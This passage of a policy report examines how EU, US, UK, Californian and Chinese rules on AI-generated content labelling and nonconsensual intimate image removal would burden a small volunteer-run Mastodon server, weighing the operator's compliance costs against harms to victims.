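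A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text in June. Under the code, providers add several layers of machine-readable marks and deployers add visible labels, and firms can sign either part (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Google has signed the code, according to Mishcon de Reya. The layers should help on Marta's server, where the metadata disappears but a watermark may survive. The largest fines are €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

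### The Digital Services Act

Marta's European duties as a host come from a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It protects a host from liability for illegal material that a user posts, as long as the host does not know about it and acts promptly once it does. It also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. In return, every host must publish a contact point, explain its moderation rules, let anyone report illegal content electronically, and tell users why it removed their posts. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must alert the authorities. The same rules apply to generated images and photographs.

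Further duties depend on size. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of up to €10 million need not publish yearly transparency reports or run a formal appeals system. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society, and the Act lists marking deepfakes as one way to reduce those risks.

The Act may not cover Marta, because it regulates services that people normally provide for payment. The EU's highest court has accepted advertising income as payment, but Marta has no advertising and takes only donations. She would be prudent to comply anyway. Mastodon already has a page for rules and a way to send users a reason when a moderator acts against them, so she would mainly need to add an address where people without accounts can report a post.

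In November 2024, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Bluesky was breaking EU rules by not publishing its number of European users or where it was legally established. The statement carried no penalty.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets the tightest deadline. Since 19 May 2026, "covered platforms" have had to remove an intimate image of an identifiable person within 48 hours of a valid request if it was published without that person's consent. The rule also covers fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Knowingly publishing any of these images has been a crime since May 2025.

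A covered platform is any website or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for users' content. The Act excludes email, broadband providers and sites that mostly carry material their owners chose. The definition sets no minimum size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule, and Congress gave it power over non-profits for this purpose. According to the law firm ZwillGen, schools and end-to-end encrypted services get no exception.

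The Act does not settle how far the rule applies abroad. IFTAS's *Take It Down Act 2025 (USA)* advises volunteers that it covers servers that operate from the United States, have American users or federate content to American audiences. The last criterion would cover nearly every Mastodon server. The FTC might struggle to collect a penalty from a volunteer in Portugal, but IFTAS points out that American payment processors and hosting companies, like the one Marta rents her server from, could put pressure on her.

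Suppose Ines, a teacher with no account on Marta's server, finds a fake nude picture of herself there at nine on a Friday evening. Her request must be in writing and include:

- her signature
- enough information to find the picture
- a statement that she believes in good faith that its publication was not consensual
- a way to contact her

Marta then has until nine on Sunday evening to delete it. She must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". These would include the same file uploaded by two other members but, on a plain reading, not a cropped version. IFTAS also describes a duty to prevent re-uploads, but the Act contains no such duty. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC only suggests that platforms consider hashing for this purpose.

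If another server's operator ignores the deletion notice from Marta's server, Ines has to send that operator a separate request, which starts another 48-hour period. On Nostr, where Wei and Tyson found an average of 34.6 copies per post, she would have to send about 35 requests, and she might not be able to find out whom to ask.

The FTC also wants a prominent explanation of the process, a reference number for each request, and an easy route for people without accounts. Marta can provide these with one web page and a mailbox, but somebody has to check the mailbox every day. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to FTC (2026) advice published on the day the rule took effect. The services that shared their finances with IFTAS took in a combined $13,933 a month, so one penalty would use up nearly four months of their combined income. But the Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably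 comply", which leaves room for leniency towards a volunteer who was away for a weekend.

Deleting everything that people report is much safer for a server operator than judging each report. The Take It Down Act protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even when the image turns out to be lawful. It sets no penalty for a false request and does not require a platform to tell the poster or hear an appeal. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". IFTAS worries that organised groups will send false reports to silence LGBTQ+ people, sex workers and journalists. These are predictions, and there is little evidence yet on how often people misuse the process. In Europe, the Digital Services Act would provide a partial check, because hosts it covers must give the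 poster reasons for a removal.

So far the authorities have concentrated on large companies and on sites that specialise in abuse. In May 2026, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 companies of the deadline, including Meta, X, Reddit and Discord, according to FOX 5 DC's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). The list did not include Mastodon or Bluesky. The FTC also sent warnings to a dozen "nudify" sites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. By early December, the agency did not appear to have sued anyone under the removal rule.

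Criminal cases have moved faster. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a child, so the sentence must reflect several counts or other offences. In June the Justice Department seized domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The closest known action on an open network is the FBI's seizure of a Mastodon server's domain in November.

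### Britain's Online Safety Act

British law requires more paperwork from a small operator. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let users see one another's content and have links with the UK, such as a significant number of British users. Neither the Act nor Ofcom, the regulator, gives a figure for "significant", so Marta cannot be sure whether a few hundred users would count.

If the Act applies, she must keep an up-to-date written assessment of how likely each of many kinds of illegal content is to appear on her server. She must also work out whether children are likely to use the service, and give people a way to complain. Ofcom recommends fewer measures for small, low-risk services than for those with more than seven million monthly British users, but the Act does not exempt hobbyists. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

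Several small services decided to close before the first duties took effect on 17 March 2025. Dee Kitchen, who ran about 300 community forums through a service called Microcosm, announced in December 2024 that they would close on 16 March. Kitchen feared personal liability that no volunteer could afford. The Hamster Forum also closed and directed its members to Instagram. Gab, a social network that most Mastodon servers had blocked, blocked British visitors after Ofcom contacted it.

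None of the three services had received a fine under the Act. The owners of the two hobby sites were reacting to what the law might cost them, and some may have overestimated it. But Ofcom does use its powers against small foreign services. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. No penalty against a Mastodon server or a Nostr relay seems to have become public.

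### California's two-million threshold

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), as amended by AB 853, leaves out small operators. It assigns duties to several kinds of company. Makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users must offer a free tool that detects their systems' output. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute and show users what they find, according to LexBlog.

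A platform counts as large if it had more than two million unique monthly users over the preceding 12 months. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the law covers social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and standalone search engines. Marta is far below the threshold. IFTAS's survey implies about a million active accounts across all 184 participating services (290 moderators × 3,500 accounts per moderator). Even together they might not reach the threshold, although the law may also count people who read without an account.

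Bluesky probably does qualify as a large platform, which could force it to change its app. The app re-encodes pictures before uploading them, which usually removes any provenance data. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, forbade large platforms to strip such data. The final law forbids them to do so knowingly. Each day of violation carries a separate $5,000 penalty, or $150,000 for a 30-day month. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can bring cases.

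### Who can carry a duty

Each of these laws attaches duties to particular parties, and each party controls only part of what happens to a post:

| Party | Existing duty | What it misses on an open network |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | EU marks, nudifier ban; California's detection tool | Models that people run and modify themselves |
| Publisher | EU visible label; US criminal offence | Anonymous posters and, in the EU, unpaid ones |
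| Host | US removal; EU reporting system; UK risk assessment | Copies on other people's servers |
| Index | California's rule for large search engines | Posts that reach followers directly |
| Client | No separate duty in these laws | Readers whose app hides the label |
| Payer | No direct duty in these laws | Publishers who don't need the money |

The duty to mark AI-generated content falls most naturally on the model maker, which can mark every item when the model creates it. Marking is also easier to enforce against a few large companies than against thousands of operators. LexBlog cites a legislative analysis that applies the same reasoning to California's rule for camera makers, since there are only a limited number of them. California also tries to reach models that people download, by banning sites that host AI models from distributing systems that do not meet the disclosure rules,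 according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Copies that people already have will keep working without marking their output.

China puts much more of the work on the host. Since September 2025, its rules have required services that distribute content to check uploaded files for an AI marker in the metadata and add a visible label if they find one. If there is no marker but the uploader says the file is AI-made, the service must label it as possibly AI-generated. With neither a marker nor a declaration, the service must label the file as suspected AI-generated if it detects traces of generation. A large platform can build such a system, but Marta would have to rewrite Mastodon to read metadata before deleting it, then run a detector whose mistakes she could not easily check.

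Laws could also place duties on hosting companies and payment firms, which are fewer in number than servers. But these companies know little about the communities they serve, and cutting off a customer is usually cheaper for them than investigating a complaint. When New York's attorney general pressed internet providers over illegal images in 2008, some dropped large parts of Usenet rather than just the offending groups. A hosting company that received Ines's complaint could likewise cut off Marta's whole server, and 3,000 birdwatchers would lose their accounts over one picture.

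### Small hosts and the people they can harm

The main argument against placing duties on small hosts is that the work of compliance does not shrink in proportion to the number of users. If a British risk assessment takes Marta 20 hours, that is 24 seconds per user. A platform with 30 million users could spend a thousand times as long, 20,000 hours, and still spend only 2.4 seconds per user. The platform also has lawyers to do the work, while Marta has to do it in her evenings. If she closes the server, her members will probably go to a large platform, as the Hamster Forum's members were encouraged to do, so a law meant to restrain the biggest companies could send them more users.

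On the other hand, a picture on a server with 3,000 users harms Ines just as badly as one on Instagram, and local people who know her may be more likely to see it there. If Marta had no duty to answer, Ines would have to find and sue an anonymous poster, or persuade a hosting company to act. If small servers were exempt, abusers would also know to post there. The case for a duty is strongest for removal on request, since the victim has already found the picture.

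Exempting services by size is simple, and California and the EU both do it to some extent, but size is hard to measure on a federated network. Marta's server has 3,000 accounts, and people on hundreds of other servers may read its members' posts. A small-server exemption from the American rule would not have to protect sites that specialise in abuse, because a separate part of the Act's definition covers them even if they are not mainly forums for users' posts.

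Dividing duties by role suits an open network better. Model makers would mark their models' output, professional publishers would disclose it, and whoever stores a picture would remove it on request. Companies with the tools and staff would still be responsible for scanning every upload or judging what is synthetic. Marta would then have to remove a picture quickly if Ines asked, but would not have to detect generated birds.

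Someone who moderates alone would still find it difficult to meet the 48-hour limit. Lawmakers could give volunteers a week, but the picture would stay up that long. Software could hide a reported picture as soon as a complete request arrived and wait for Marta to review it. That would protect Ines at once, though anyone willing to sign a false statement could hide a lawful photograph for a weekend. Many small servers could also share a team that answers requests every day. IFTAS did something similar for child abuse images on eight servers, and stopped when it could no longer pay for the work.
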